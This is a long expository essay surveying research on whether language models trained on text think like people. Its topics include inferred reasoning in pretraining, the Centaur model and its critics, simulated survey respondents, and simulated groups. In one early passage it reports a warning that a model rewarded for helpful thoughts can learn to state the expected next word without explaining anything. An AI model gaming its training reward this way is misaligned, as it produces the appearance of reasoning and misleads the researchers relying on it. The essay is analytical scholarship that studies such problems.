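A model's thought can help it predict a text without resembling anything the writer thought. In one of RPT's examples, the model has to predict the word after "we can go over some". It considers common continuations, such as "examples" and "steps", then looks for clues in the page's headings. A reader might guess the next word this way, but the writer presumably already had something in mind to go over.

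The amount of thought also differs from a writer's, since people do not usually deliberate for a page before each word. In tests of RLP, average accuracy rose from 11.5% when the model could write at most 64 tokens of thought to 42.2% when it could write 2,048. In training, all of this thought came before a single token of text.

Thoughts that a model infers from a finished text have a different problem, because the model can build a tidy argument for a conclusion that is already in the text. One document in the study by Ruan and colleagues informally explains principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Its author writes about distances and sums of squares. GPT-4o-mini's inferred thought includes eigenvectors and the Rayleigh quotient, more advanced ideas that the author may not have known. The inferred thought could help a model learn mathematics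 either way.

The style of generated thoughts is no better as evidence of how a writer reasoned. The judges' thoughts that Ishibashi and colleagues generated include "Hmm", "Aha!" and reminders to double-check. The researchers wanted the thoughts to sound human, so these expressions don't show that a judge hesitated.

Different thoughts can also lead to the same words. Someone reviewing a kettle may write "I would return it" because it leaks or because another shop sells it for less. If both reasons make the sentence equally probable, the model gets the same reward for either one, whichever was true. More of the review might show which reason was true, but only if the reviewer left some trace of it.

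Some thoughts leave no trace in the text. Suppose an engineer tested a kettle's lid for a week before finding the fault in the seal, and would have written the same report without that week. Knowing about the week would not improve predictions of the report, so this training would not teach a model to infer it. The method is therefore more likely to recover thoughts that shaped a text's wording than failed attempts that the writer left out.

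A thought may help a model predict the next word only by hinting at it. Dong and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for helpful thoughts can learn to repeat the expected word in the thought. For example, the thought "the next word is probably 'seal'" may make "seal" more probable without explaining anything about the leak.

### How to test whether the thoughts match

The researchers mostly judged inferred thoughts by how well a model trained on them predicted text or solved problems. To find out whether the thoughts resemble the writers' own, they would need finished texts together with records of how people wrote them, such as the think-aloud transcripts and keystroke logs described earlier. A researcher could have a model infer the missing thoughts from the finished text alone, then compare them with the record.

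The Game of 24 would be a good first test. A model could estimate, from a player's solution alone, how likely it is that the player worked towards an intermediate goal, such as making a six. The players Wurgaft and colleagues recorded rarely mentioned such goals, so a model that inferred one for most solutions would probably be writing neat explanations rather than recovering what players did. Some players may have had a goal without mentioning it, so comparing the model's inferences with what players said would work better for steps that people usually say aloud.

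The test would also need to compare people. If two players give the same answer but reach it differently, no model could infer from the answer alone which player used which method. It could still get the proportions right, for example by assigning a 30% probability to a method that 30% of such players used. When the finished texts differ, the model should also assign a higher probability to a writer's own record than to the record of someone else who worked on the same problem. Otherwise, it may have learned only how people generally approach the problem.

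Keystroke logs allow a similar test for longer texts. Researchers could give a model a finished paragraph and have it predict which sentence the writer added last, or what the writer deleted. They would need logs that were not in the model's training data, and they would have to compare its predictions with those of simple rules, such as assuming that people write sentences in the order they appear.

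A model could match a transcript perfectly without having found the causes of a decision, since people's own accounts can be wrong. To test whether it has found them, researchers need experiments in which they control an influence, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the position of identical stockings. In a similar experiment, researchers could ask shoppers to write a short review of the pair they chose, then have a model infer the thoughts behind each review. If the model attributed the choices to the feel of the material, it might agree with the shoppers and still miss the effect of position.

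## Do models trained on text think as people do, or only answer as they do?

In an experiment, psychologists control what each participant sees and record how they respond, so they can compare a model with people choice by choice. Even a close match doesn't show that the model reached its answers as people did. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers compares this to an analogue and a digital clock, which can agree on the time while working in completely different ways, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprinted news report from *Science*.

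### How Centaur was made

Bowers was criticising Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, includes gambling, memory, learning and planning tasks.

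In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens. The text contains the instructions followed by, for each tree in turn, its leafiness and branchiness, the key the participant pressed to accept or reject it, and the resulting points.

Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict which keys people had pressed. They added 0.15% more parameters and trained only those, so Centaur's knowledge of language comes almost entirely from Llama's earlier training on text.

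### How well it predicted people

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the remaining participants and on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the responses people actually gave. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular kinds of task.

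| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Without any training on Psych-101, Llama predicted new people's choices about as well as the specialised models, which researchers had fitted to other participants' data. Llama's accuracy came partly from what it had learned from its corpus and partly from each person's earlier choices, which its input included. Someone who has pressed the same key ten times will probably press it again.

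The comparison also put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, but the comparison used one set of parameters for everyone.

Later evidence suggests that models learn something about human behaviour by predicting text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used a larger dataset, Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Newer base models predicted people's responses better than older ones, but post-training made almost every model worse at this. The average decline was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training, but it grew with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models. One possible reason is that post-training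 rewards correct answers and so removes human biases that the base model had learned.

### When Centaur makes its own choices

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session, because for each prediction the model is given the person's real choices so far. If someone presses one key 50 times and then another key 50 times, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule produces the whole session itself, it never switches keys.

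Binz and colleagues tested Centaur by feeding its own choices back into it. In the horizon task, where players choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. Centaur also explored the less familiar option about as much as people did.

Namazova and colleagues examined how behaviour changed within a session and found that Centaur differed clearly from people. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not. The two studies may disagree because they used different measures, since a player can earn a normal total while exploring at the wrong times.

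In another of their tests, one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur adjusted only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. A post-trained version of Llama was worse at predicting individual choices but switched more convincingly. They compared the models with a simulated learner rather than real people.

A third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players must discover an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. This test was not in Centaur's training data. Centaur stuck with old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

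### Memory and response times

Bowers and his colleagues tested the model Centaur on tasks where people have well-known limits. It recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually remember about seven. When they prompted it for fast reactions, it gave response times of 1 millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that the model lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition.

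The memory result follows from Centaur's design. A transformer can use any earlier token in its input, and the texts in Psych-101 could be up to about 32,000 tokens long, so nothing in the design makes the eighth digit harder to remember than the seventh.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Wrong* that some transcripts in Psych-101 include people's response times, so Centaur learned to predict them as text. A transcript might say that someone pressed X in 753 milliseconds, but Centaur can write "753" without taking that long, so the response times it produces don't measure anything it did. They also note that the people in these experiments saw things such as colours on a screen, while Centaur received only words for them. Binz and colleagues did not give people the text versions to check whether they behaved the same way.

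Binz and colleagues do have indirect evidence about response times. People tend to take longer over choices when they are less certain, a regularity known as Hick's law. A statistical model based on the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 75% for one based on Llama's.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) replies that this uncertainty is calculated from the predicted choices, so it provides no separate evidence about how Centaur works. Any model that predicted the choices equally well would probably pass the same test.

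Binz and colleagues used the internal states of Centaur and Llama to predict the brain activity recorded in scans of 94 people doing a planning task, and Centaur's predicted it better. Orr and colleagues argue that this advantage reflects information about the task, which both the brain and the model must represent in some form. Better predictions don't show that the two use that information in the same way.

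### Did Centaur use the instructions?

A model might also predict people's choices from patterns in their key presses, without using information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks on which Centaur matched people best. They removed the instructions in one condition, removed everything except the key presses in another, and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J in a third.

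Centaur's predictions got worse in all three conditions. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two tasks when it had only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat the same key, instead of understanding the instructions.

The study measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, and its predictions became less accurate after the change. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* wrongly reported that Centaur "continued to choose the correct answers."

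The results with key presses alone show how much these patterns can reveal. The order to answer J is harder to interpret, because Centaur was trained to predict what a person would do, and the transcripts showed people repeatedly pressing other keys. Even someone who understood the order perfectly would expect those people to keep ignoring it.

A later study suggests that Centaur does use information about the task. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) compared Centaur with Llama on nine experiments in which programmers read code and answered questions about it. These tasks were much more complex than those in Psych-101. Centaur predicted the programmers' answers better than Llama in seven of the experiments.

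When Lehmen and colleagues removed each programmer's earlier answers, Centaur's overall advantage over Llama grew from 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, so Llama had depended on those answers more. Removing the code or the task description reduced the advantage to about 0.13. Centaur therefore benefited more from information about the task than Llama did, although some of its advantage came simply from its training on one-character answers.

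*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes fourteen smaller models trained on data from Psych-101. It finds that the models adapted how they used information to suit each task, in ways that shortcuts alone would not easily explain. Larger models had little advantage on familiar experiments but did better on new ones.

### Equally good predictions from other models

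If models with very different mechanisms predict people's behavior equally well, good predictions are weak evidence for any one mechanism. Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show this with the two-step task, a planning game in Psych-101. Players choose one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. They then choose one of two aliens on the planet where they land, who may have treasure.

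The game can distinguish two ways of choosing. Suppose a rocket flies to the planet it reaches less often, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will take the same rocket again, while one who plans will take the other, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people mostly repeat, some mostly plan and others do both. In the simulations by Binz and colleagues, Centaur's runs varied in the same way.

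Da Pelo and colleagues told five ordinary language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the game's rewards but did not train them on Psych-101. The models assigned people's choices a geometric average probability of 56% to 58%, close to Centaur's 60%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the probabilities by repeatedly sampling answers, whereas Binz and colleagues read Centaur's directly.

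In a further check, Da Pelo and colleagues removed information about the current trial's reward, and two of the models fell to 51% and 50%, about the same as flipping a coin. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model can match Centaur from a general description of the game.

Stronger evidence comes from *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) by Binz and Schulz, who also co-authored Centaur. They built a model called CORE from mechanisms that psychologists had already proposed. CORE stores associations between events and gradually forgets them. It records the difference between what happened and what it predicted, so it doesn't keep storing what it has already learned.

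Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about seven million choices from 137 experiments and on no other text. It predicted new choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with roughly a hundred-thousandth as many parameters, and better than a transformer of matching configuration in all 62. Much of what people do in these experiments therefore seems predictable without anything a model learns from books and websites.

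When Binz and Schulz ran CORE as a simulated participant, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects overall but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgement. For example, it failed to detect ungrammatical sentences, probably because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. A large corpus may be most useful for predicting judgements like these, which depend on what people learned before the experiment.

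Good predictions don't prove that CORE works like human memory, but researchers can remove one of its mechanisms and see what changes. With forgetting removed, for instance, it reproduced 42 of the effects instead of 50. It also failed to reproduce some effects of learning, such as the benefit people get from practising one rule at a time rather than mixing two.

### What prediction is good for

A model can be useful even if it works nothing like a person. Namazova and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A reliable simulated participant could likewise help psychologists plan an experiment before recruiting anyone. Namazova and colleagues do not think Centaur is reliable enough for that yet.

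Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used a language model to generate the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating only to break ties.

The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that weighed both considerations fitted the data about as well as Centaur. Unlike Centaur, the new rule is simple enough for psychologists to understand and test.

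Orr and colleagues accept that Centaur may have practical uses, but they don't think it can lead to a theory of the mind. A theory has to rule some things out. Theories of memory, for example, would be hard to defend if people remembered long lists better than short ones, but a model like Centaur could learn to predict that pattern just as easily as the real one.

### Tracking what other people believe

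A model might learn about people from ordinary text as well as from experiments, since novels, gossip and news reports often describe what someone knows or wrongly believes. In *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2023), Trott, Jones and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to track beliefs from such text alone.

The researchers used short stories in which one character moves an object while another either watches or is away. If the second character was away, a reader should expect that character to look for the object in its old place. The researchers also varied which place each story mentioned first and last, so that a model could not succeed just by choosing the last one mentioned.

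GPT-3's predictions depended on what the character knew, but GPT-3 did worse than people. The character's knowledge also affected people's answers in ways that GPT-3's predictions did not account for. Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to language may explain part, but not all, of how people learn to reason about other minds.

Later language models did better than GPT-3. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on stories about false beliefs, though it had trouble recognising tactless remarks. But GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, so its success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

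Even a perfect score would not show how the test-taker reached the answers. A model could answer these questions by keeping track of who was present at each event. A person might do the same, or might imagine being the character who comes back into the room.

### What would show a shared process

Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a similar debate about image recognition. Many researchers infer that neural networks recognise objects as people do from the fact that the networks are about as accurate. Bowers and colleagues argue that this evidence is weak and call for severe tests, which a model that worked differently from people would probably fail.

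Da Pelo and colleagues tried to judge Centaur by its design instead. They listed what psychologists think people need for the two-step task, including limited memory, a way to plan using the rockets' usual routes, and learning from each reward. Centaur met only the requirement to keep information available during a trial. But they counted learning only if it changed the model's parameters. This may be too strict, because a transformer can respond to a reward in its input without any change to its parameters.

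Behaviour can provide evidence too, if researchers examine errors as well as overall accuracy. A model that shares a human process should make the same errors in the same circumstances. But text contains many human errors, especially in forum threads and think-aloud transcripts, and a model can learn to copy an error without sharing its cause. For example, a model that can remember the eighth digit of a number might still leave it out because it has learned that people often forget it.

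Researchers can look for the cause by changing how hard the task is. People remember more digits when some of them form a familiar date, and Da Pelo and colleagues cite research showing that people plan less in the two-step task when they have to keep other things in mind. Finished text rarely records what else its writer was trying to remember, but a model with a similar memory limit should show both effects without having learned them as facts about people.

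Researchers could also simulate time pressure by limiting how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, then check whether its errors resemble those of people in a hurry. Apart from keystroke logs, text gives little sign of whether a sentence took ten seconds or an hour to write.

The most informative test is to intervene, because different processes can produce the same text until something changes. Suppose researchers tell players of the two-step task that the two rockets have swapped routes. Someone who plans should change rockets immediately, while someone who repeats rewarded choices will need several more trials. Researchers can run the same test on a model and can also alter its internal representation of the routes to see whether its choices change as they would if it were planning.

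A corpus can include reports of such experiments, so a model may have been trained on how people responded. Researchers therefore need experiments whose results were not in the training text and for which rival accounts of the process predict different results.

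## Can text show how groups form opinions and behave?

Knowing a lot about each member of a group may not be enough to predict what the group will do. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once enough others have. One person will riot alone, another needs one other rioter, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually everyone riots. But if the person who needed one other rioter had needed two, the riot would have ended with a single rioter. The two crowds differ by one member, yet someone who saw only the outcomes might conclude that one was violent and the other peaceful.

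Text has an advantage for studying groups because people often influence one another in writing. When someone posts that their kettle leaks, another owner may read the post, check their own kettle and reply "mine too". The thread is part of the social process as well as a record of it. Reviewers also read earlier reviews, and judges respond in writing to lawyers' arguments and to other courts.

Most votes, purchases and threats leave no public text. A customer may switch brands without telling anyone, and a retailer may threaten a supplier by phone. A court's opinion gives the reasons a majority agreed to sign, but not what the judges conceded to one another in private. Silence is even harder to interpret, since people who don't object to a post may agree with it, be indifferent, or fear the replies.

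Even a complete thread can be ambiguous. If ten owners report a leak, each may have discovered it alone, or nine may have looked for one only after reading the first post. Deleting that post early would have prevented the other nine complaints only in the second case.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers study opinion by prompting a language model to answer as a described person would, a method Lisa Argyle and colleagues set out in 2023. The researcher describes a person by traits such as age, region and politics, adds a survey question, and records the model's answer. Repeating this with descriptions that match a population produces a simulated poll. The method relies on the model having learned from its corpus how people of each description tend to answer.

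*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the largest test so far, found only a weak match between individual people and their simulations, with an average correlation of 0.20. The study made a "digital twin" of each of 1,784 Americans by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share misinformation.

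| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average gap between the simulated and actual answers, as a percentage of the scale's range. It can be high even when the simulation reveals nothing about individuals. If half of a group answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and half answers 5, a program that always answers 4 is 83% accurate but doesn't distinguish between the two halves.

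The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers. Their estimates of the average opinion were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people. Adding more twins would not reduce this error, just as enlarging a biased corpus does not remove its bias. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

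The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. This resembles the bias in who writes text on the web, though the study did not trace the difference in accuracy to the training text.

Earlier simulations had similar problems. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, asked ChatGPT to answer as various Americans would when rating their feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but individual ratings varied too little, and the results shifted with small changes in prompt wording. The relationships between people's traits and their ratings also often differed from those in the survey.

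When simulated respondents vary too little, small differences can look important. Suppose women rate a group five points higher than men do in both a real survey and a simulated one, but the standard deviation of ratings is 25 among people and 10 among simulated respondents. That gap is 0.2 standard deviations in the real survey and 0.5 in the simulated one. The simulated survey's margin of error would also be too narrow, so a researcher would be too confident in the result.

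### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models are much better at predicting how a message or a change in circumstances affects people on average. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this on 70 survey experiments with 119,330 Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate people's responses under each experimental condition, calculated the differences between conditions, and compared these with 469 real effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for 476 effects.

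Memorised results cannot explain all of this, because the correlation remained high for studies not yet published or posted at GPT-4's training cutoff.

A model can predict effects well even if it is poor at predicting individuals or average opinions. Let m₀ and m₁ be people's true average answers without and with a message, and suppose that the model's averages are both too high by b. The predicted effect is

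(m₁ + b) − (m₀ + b) = m₁ − m₀,

so the bias cancels. Averaging over many people also removes most of the differences between individuals that the model fails to predict. A bias that changes with the message would not cancel.

Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If every prediction were twice the true effect, the correlation would be 1, but a campaign predicted to change four minds in a hundred would change two. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

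The model's predictions correlated less strongly with the results for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Experts' pooled forecasts were no better. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, which test people in everyday settings. Accuracy was lower for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, where other people's reactions probably matter a lot. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the models' training text may have included some of the results.

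A model's exposure to published studies seems to affect some simulations. People tend to keep whichever option someone has preselected for them. The digital twins tested by Peng and colleagues showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. A model trained on psychology papers may therefore predict what psychologists have reported without having learned why people behave that way.

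Models also have trouble reproducing effects that depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 that recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, as when a warning about leaks puts shoppers off a kettle only if they can see that other customers have complained. Researchers often need interactions to choose between mechanisms, because two theories may both predict that the warning reduces sales, but under different conditions.

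Such errors matter less if researchers use simulations only to choose which experiments to run. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) suggests using them to pilot large policy changes. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated subjects unreliable replacements for people, and instead studies how to use model predictions alongside human data. But *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about human behaviour.

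### How post-training changes the sample

Most of these studies used models that had been through post-training. In a common form of it, the developer rewards preferred answers while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The ideal result of this process is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where x is the prompt, y an answer, r its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Each answer keeps its original probability multiplied by a weight, much as selection weights each text by its chance of entering a corpus. Post-training therefore acts like another filter.

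Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a survey question and 40% answer no, and a base model reproduces these shares exactly. If the reward gives "yes" four times the weight of "no", the share of yes answers rises to 2.4/2.8, or 86%. The simulated population has the wrong average and disagrees much less than the real one.

*The Third Ambition* (Neuman and Coleman, 2026) describes post-training as a layer of norms that developers add to what a model has learned. These norms discourage insults, threats and stereotypes, so the model's answers reveal less about how people express prejudice.

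The slight drop in accuracy that Binz and colleagues found after post-training suggests that this matters in practice. A researcher's guide, *AI-generated survey data*, recommends base models for simulating American opinion. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more trusting than the people they simulated and more willing to accept hiring by algorithm. They also matched people less well on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. Peng and colleagues could not tell whether post-training, the training text or the developer's standing instructions to the model had caused these biases.

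GPT-4 predicted experimental effects well despite its post-training. If post-training makes all of a model's answers more polite by the same amount, the shift cancels out when researchers compare two conditions. The shift does more damage to estimates of how many people hold a view or how strongly they disagree.

### Predicting the politics of a pandemic

A model cannot reflect changes in attitudes that happen after its training text ends, as Lin (2025) warns in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*. In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) used this limitation to study whether American liberals and conservatives were already inclined to disagree about COVID-19 before politicians and commentators took sides. They used GPT-3, a model without post-training whose training text ended in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic reached the United States.

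Each prompt began by describing the speaker as either a strong liberal, lifelong Democrat and Hillary Clinton voter, or a strong conservative, lifelong Republican and Donald Trump voter. It introduced the pandemic as one of the biggest political issues and mentioned "a lot of controversy" around one of 49 subjects, such as whether masks should be mandatory. It ended with words such as "I believe this is a" for GPT-3 to continue.

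The researchers wrote 179 versions of the questions, used each with both speakers, and generated 500 answers to each prompt, or 179,000 in all. Another model converted every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For most questions, the score was

s = cos(v, g) − cos(v, b),

where v, g and b are the vectors for the answer, "good idea" and "bad idea", and cos measures how similar two vectors are. If the liberal speaker's answers had a higher average score, GPT-3 had predicted that liberals would be more favourable. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if surveys later found a partisan gap in the same direction.

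GPT-3 predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. Its liberal speaker was more likely to plan to wear a mask and get vaccinated, and to support mandates and business closures. As a check, the researchers asked it about 37 established issues, such as abortion and gun control, and most wordings gave the right direction for 35 of them.

Text written before the pandemic contained associations that linked liberals with support for strict measures and conservatives with resistance to them, and GPT-3 had learned enough of these associations to apply them to a disease that nobody had written about. This result is more surprising than it may now seem, because someone in 2019 might reasonably have predicted the opposite. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and some liberals had long distrusted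 vaccines and the companies that make them.

Those associations may have had little to do with disease. Many of the questions mentioned mandates, requirements or letting individuals choose, and American conservatives had opposed various mandates for years. A model that had learned only this could answer many of the questions correctly. GPT-3 wrongly predicted that conservatives would be more afraid of the virus. But it also wrongly predicted that they would favour requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars, so it was not simply matching conservatives with opposition to rules.

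The prompts also described the issues to GPT-3 as controversial, whereas the earliest surveys about the virus found relatively little partisan division. The model therefore had to predict only which side each party would take, not whether they would disagree. The 84% is the share of gaps whose direction the model predicted correctly, and it doesn't measure accuracy about their size. Many of the 49 questions were closely related, so they were not independent tests, but multilevel statistical models still put the success rate well above chance.

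The study also cannot establish what caused the division. Voters may apply values such as freedom or safety to each new issue, or loyal voters may adopt the positions their party leaders choose. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that existing ideology shaped the response to the pandemic, and that Trump's early statements matched a tendency his supporters already had. But the surveys would show the same gaps if leaders chose positions that suited their parties' existing rhetoric and voters then followed them. GPT-3's training text also contained many years of politicians' arguments and their supporters' replies, so what it had learned about conservatives may have resulted from leaders' earlier influence.

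To tell these accounts apart, researchers would need to know how Republicans would have responded if Trump had championed masks from the start. They could get closer to an answer by running experiments on a new issue and telling only some voters their party's position before asking for their opinion.

The researchers also had GPT-3 give reasons by adding "This is because" to some of its answers. Its liberal speakers more often justified vaccination by citing trust in scientists and the government, and its conservative speakers more often opposed it, citing distrust. Conservative speakers who said they feared the virus often called it a foreign weapon, while liberal speakers who did not fear it often expressed confidence in science. A partisan might find these reasons acceptable in public, but Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be what produced GPT-3's answers, just as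 people's explanations may not reveal what caused their own answers.

The researchers suggest that wrong predictions may mark points where history departed from its expected course. For example, conservatives might have supported strict measures if leaders had presented the virus as a foreign threat. This is plausible, but a wrong prediction may also be the model's mistake. If correct predictions are taken as evidence that history was predictable, and wrong ones as evidence that it changed course, no result could count against the method. Researchers would need independent evidence of a change, such as surveys from before and after a speech.

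### Studying what people say in public

Neuman and Coleman propose using language models to study public discourse rather than as substitutes for people. They call a trained model a "condensate", a compressed record of how people argue, justify themselves and negotiate norms in writing, and treat its answers as samples from that record. On this view, the pandemic study is evidence about the arguments available to American partisans in 2019, whether or not any particular voter believed them.

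Researchers can study this record by changing a prompt one detail at a time, for instance to see when appeals to loyalty replace appeals to fairness. They can also train a small add-on module on text from one culture or period while leaving the original model unchanged. Swapping modules shows how the added text affects the answers. Prompting a model to use only what it learned from Hindi text is less reliable, because a model does not store each language's text separately.

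This approach requires less of a model than simulating respondents does. To learn which complaints about a kettle people consider legitimate, a researcher doesn't need to know how many owners would complain or whether they would buy the same brand again. But a model's answers may still misrepresent the discourse it learned from, so researchers need to check them against real texts. Checking is hardest for questions nobody has written about, where a model would also be most useful.

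Comparing several models is of limited help. Neuman and Coleman would count agreement between different models as a finding, but they also think most models are trained on largely the same text. The agreement may therefore reflect public discourse, or only the sources that the models' developers all used.

### Groups of simulated people

In the best test so far of whether simulated groups behave like real ones, the simulation predicted the direction of five of six effects. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated groups with 771 real ones that had discussed foreign policy in online chatrooms. In 406 groups the members were equals, and in 365 a leader made the final decision after hearing from advisers.

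The experiments tested three biases. People may take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved, read more hostile intent into a military incident when it causes deaths, and think less of a proposal if it comes from an adversary. Each bias was tested in two kinds of group, which gave six effects to predict.

The researchers created one GPT-4o agent for each participant and gave it a description based on a real person's survey answers. In each round, the agents received the discussion so far and either added a message or passed. After the discussion, each agent privately recorded a decision. The group's decision was the median answer in groups of equals and the leader's answer in groups with a leader.

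The simulation got the direction of one effect wrong, for leaders judging an adversary's proposal, though the real effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Under a stricter standard that also considered statistical significance, simulated and real groups agreed in four of six cases. With so few cases, guessing each direction by coin toss would get at least five right about 11% of the time.

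These experiments also provide little evidence about whether the simulated discussions worked like real ones. In the original study, discussion did not significantly reduce any of the biases, so a model could predict the groups' results just from how individuals respond. GPT-4o had already reproduced the pattern of results for individuals. The original study was published in 2022, so its results may also have been in GPT-4o's training text.

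The simulated members often agreed too much. In groups with a leader, their final answers on the military incident and the adversary's proposal were more alike than real members' answers. When discussing the incident, simulated members tended to focus on the phrase "without further information" and agree that they needed more information. On the choice about lives, however, they disagreed slightly more than real members, with an average variance of 0.178 compared with 0.142.

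Members of Granovetter's crowd need, on average, between 49 and 50 other rioters before they join in. A simulation that gave everyone this average threshold would describe the typical member almost perfectly but fail to predict the riot, because without variation in thresholds nobody would start.

GPT-4o also failed to identify which people each bias affected most. Of 108 comparisons between individuals with different traits, such as age or ideology, six showed a clear difference only among people, 11 only in the simulation, and none in both. In the individual experiments, Zhu and colleagues tried using simulated answers to correct small, skewed samples of people. This reduced the error in 40.7% of 120,000 trials but increased it on average.

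Other simulations produced behaviour that looks more distinctively social. Zhu and colleagues describe agents that settled on shared names for things through repeated exchanges, and others that formed ties with like-minded agents and grew more polarised. But agents could arrive at a shared name by copying the one others had used most often. People may do this too, or they may choose a name because it is useful or because someone they admire uses it.

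Direct comparisons with people are more informative. Zhu and colleagues cite one in which human and simulated groups worked on the same reasoning task. Both kinds of group improved on their average member's first answer more often than on their best member's. The simulated groups reached agreement sooner, so their discussions differed from the human ones even though the final results were similar.

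A harder test would use an issue on which discussion changes people's minds. Zhu and colleagues suggest a polarised topic, where the same evidence might persuade some advisers and harden the views of others. Researchers could randomly vary who speaks first, or remove one influential member, and check whether real and simulated groups change in the same way. They would also need to record who stayed silent and ask those people why, because the chat log alone would not show whether they agreed.

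## Can old texts show how people in the past thought?

Researchers can't ask people who lived in 1900 what they were thinking, and most of the remaining evidence is in writing. Libraries have let Google scan millions of old books, so researchers can count how often phrases appear in them over time. Changes in these counts may reflect changes in how people thought, but the counts also change when the collection gains a different kind of book.

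### A surge of depressed language

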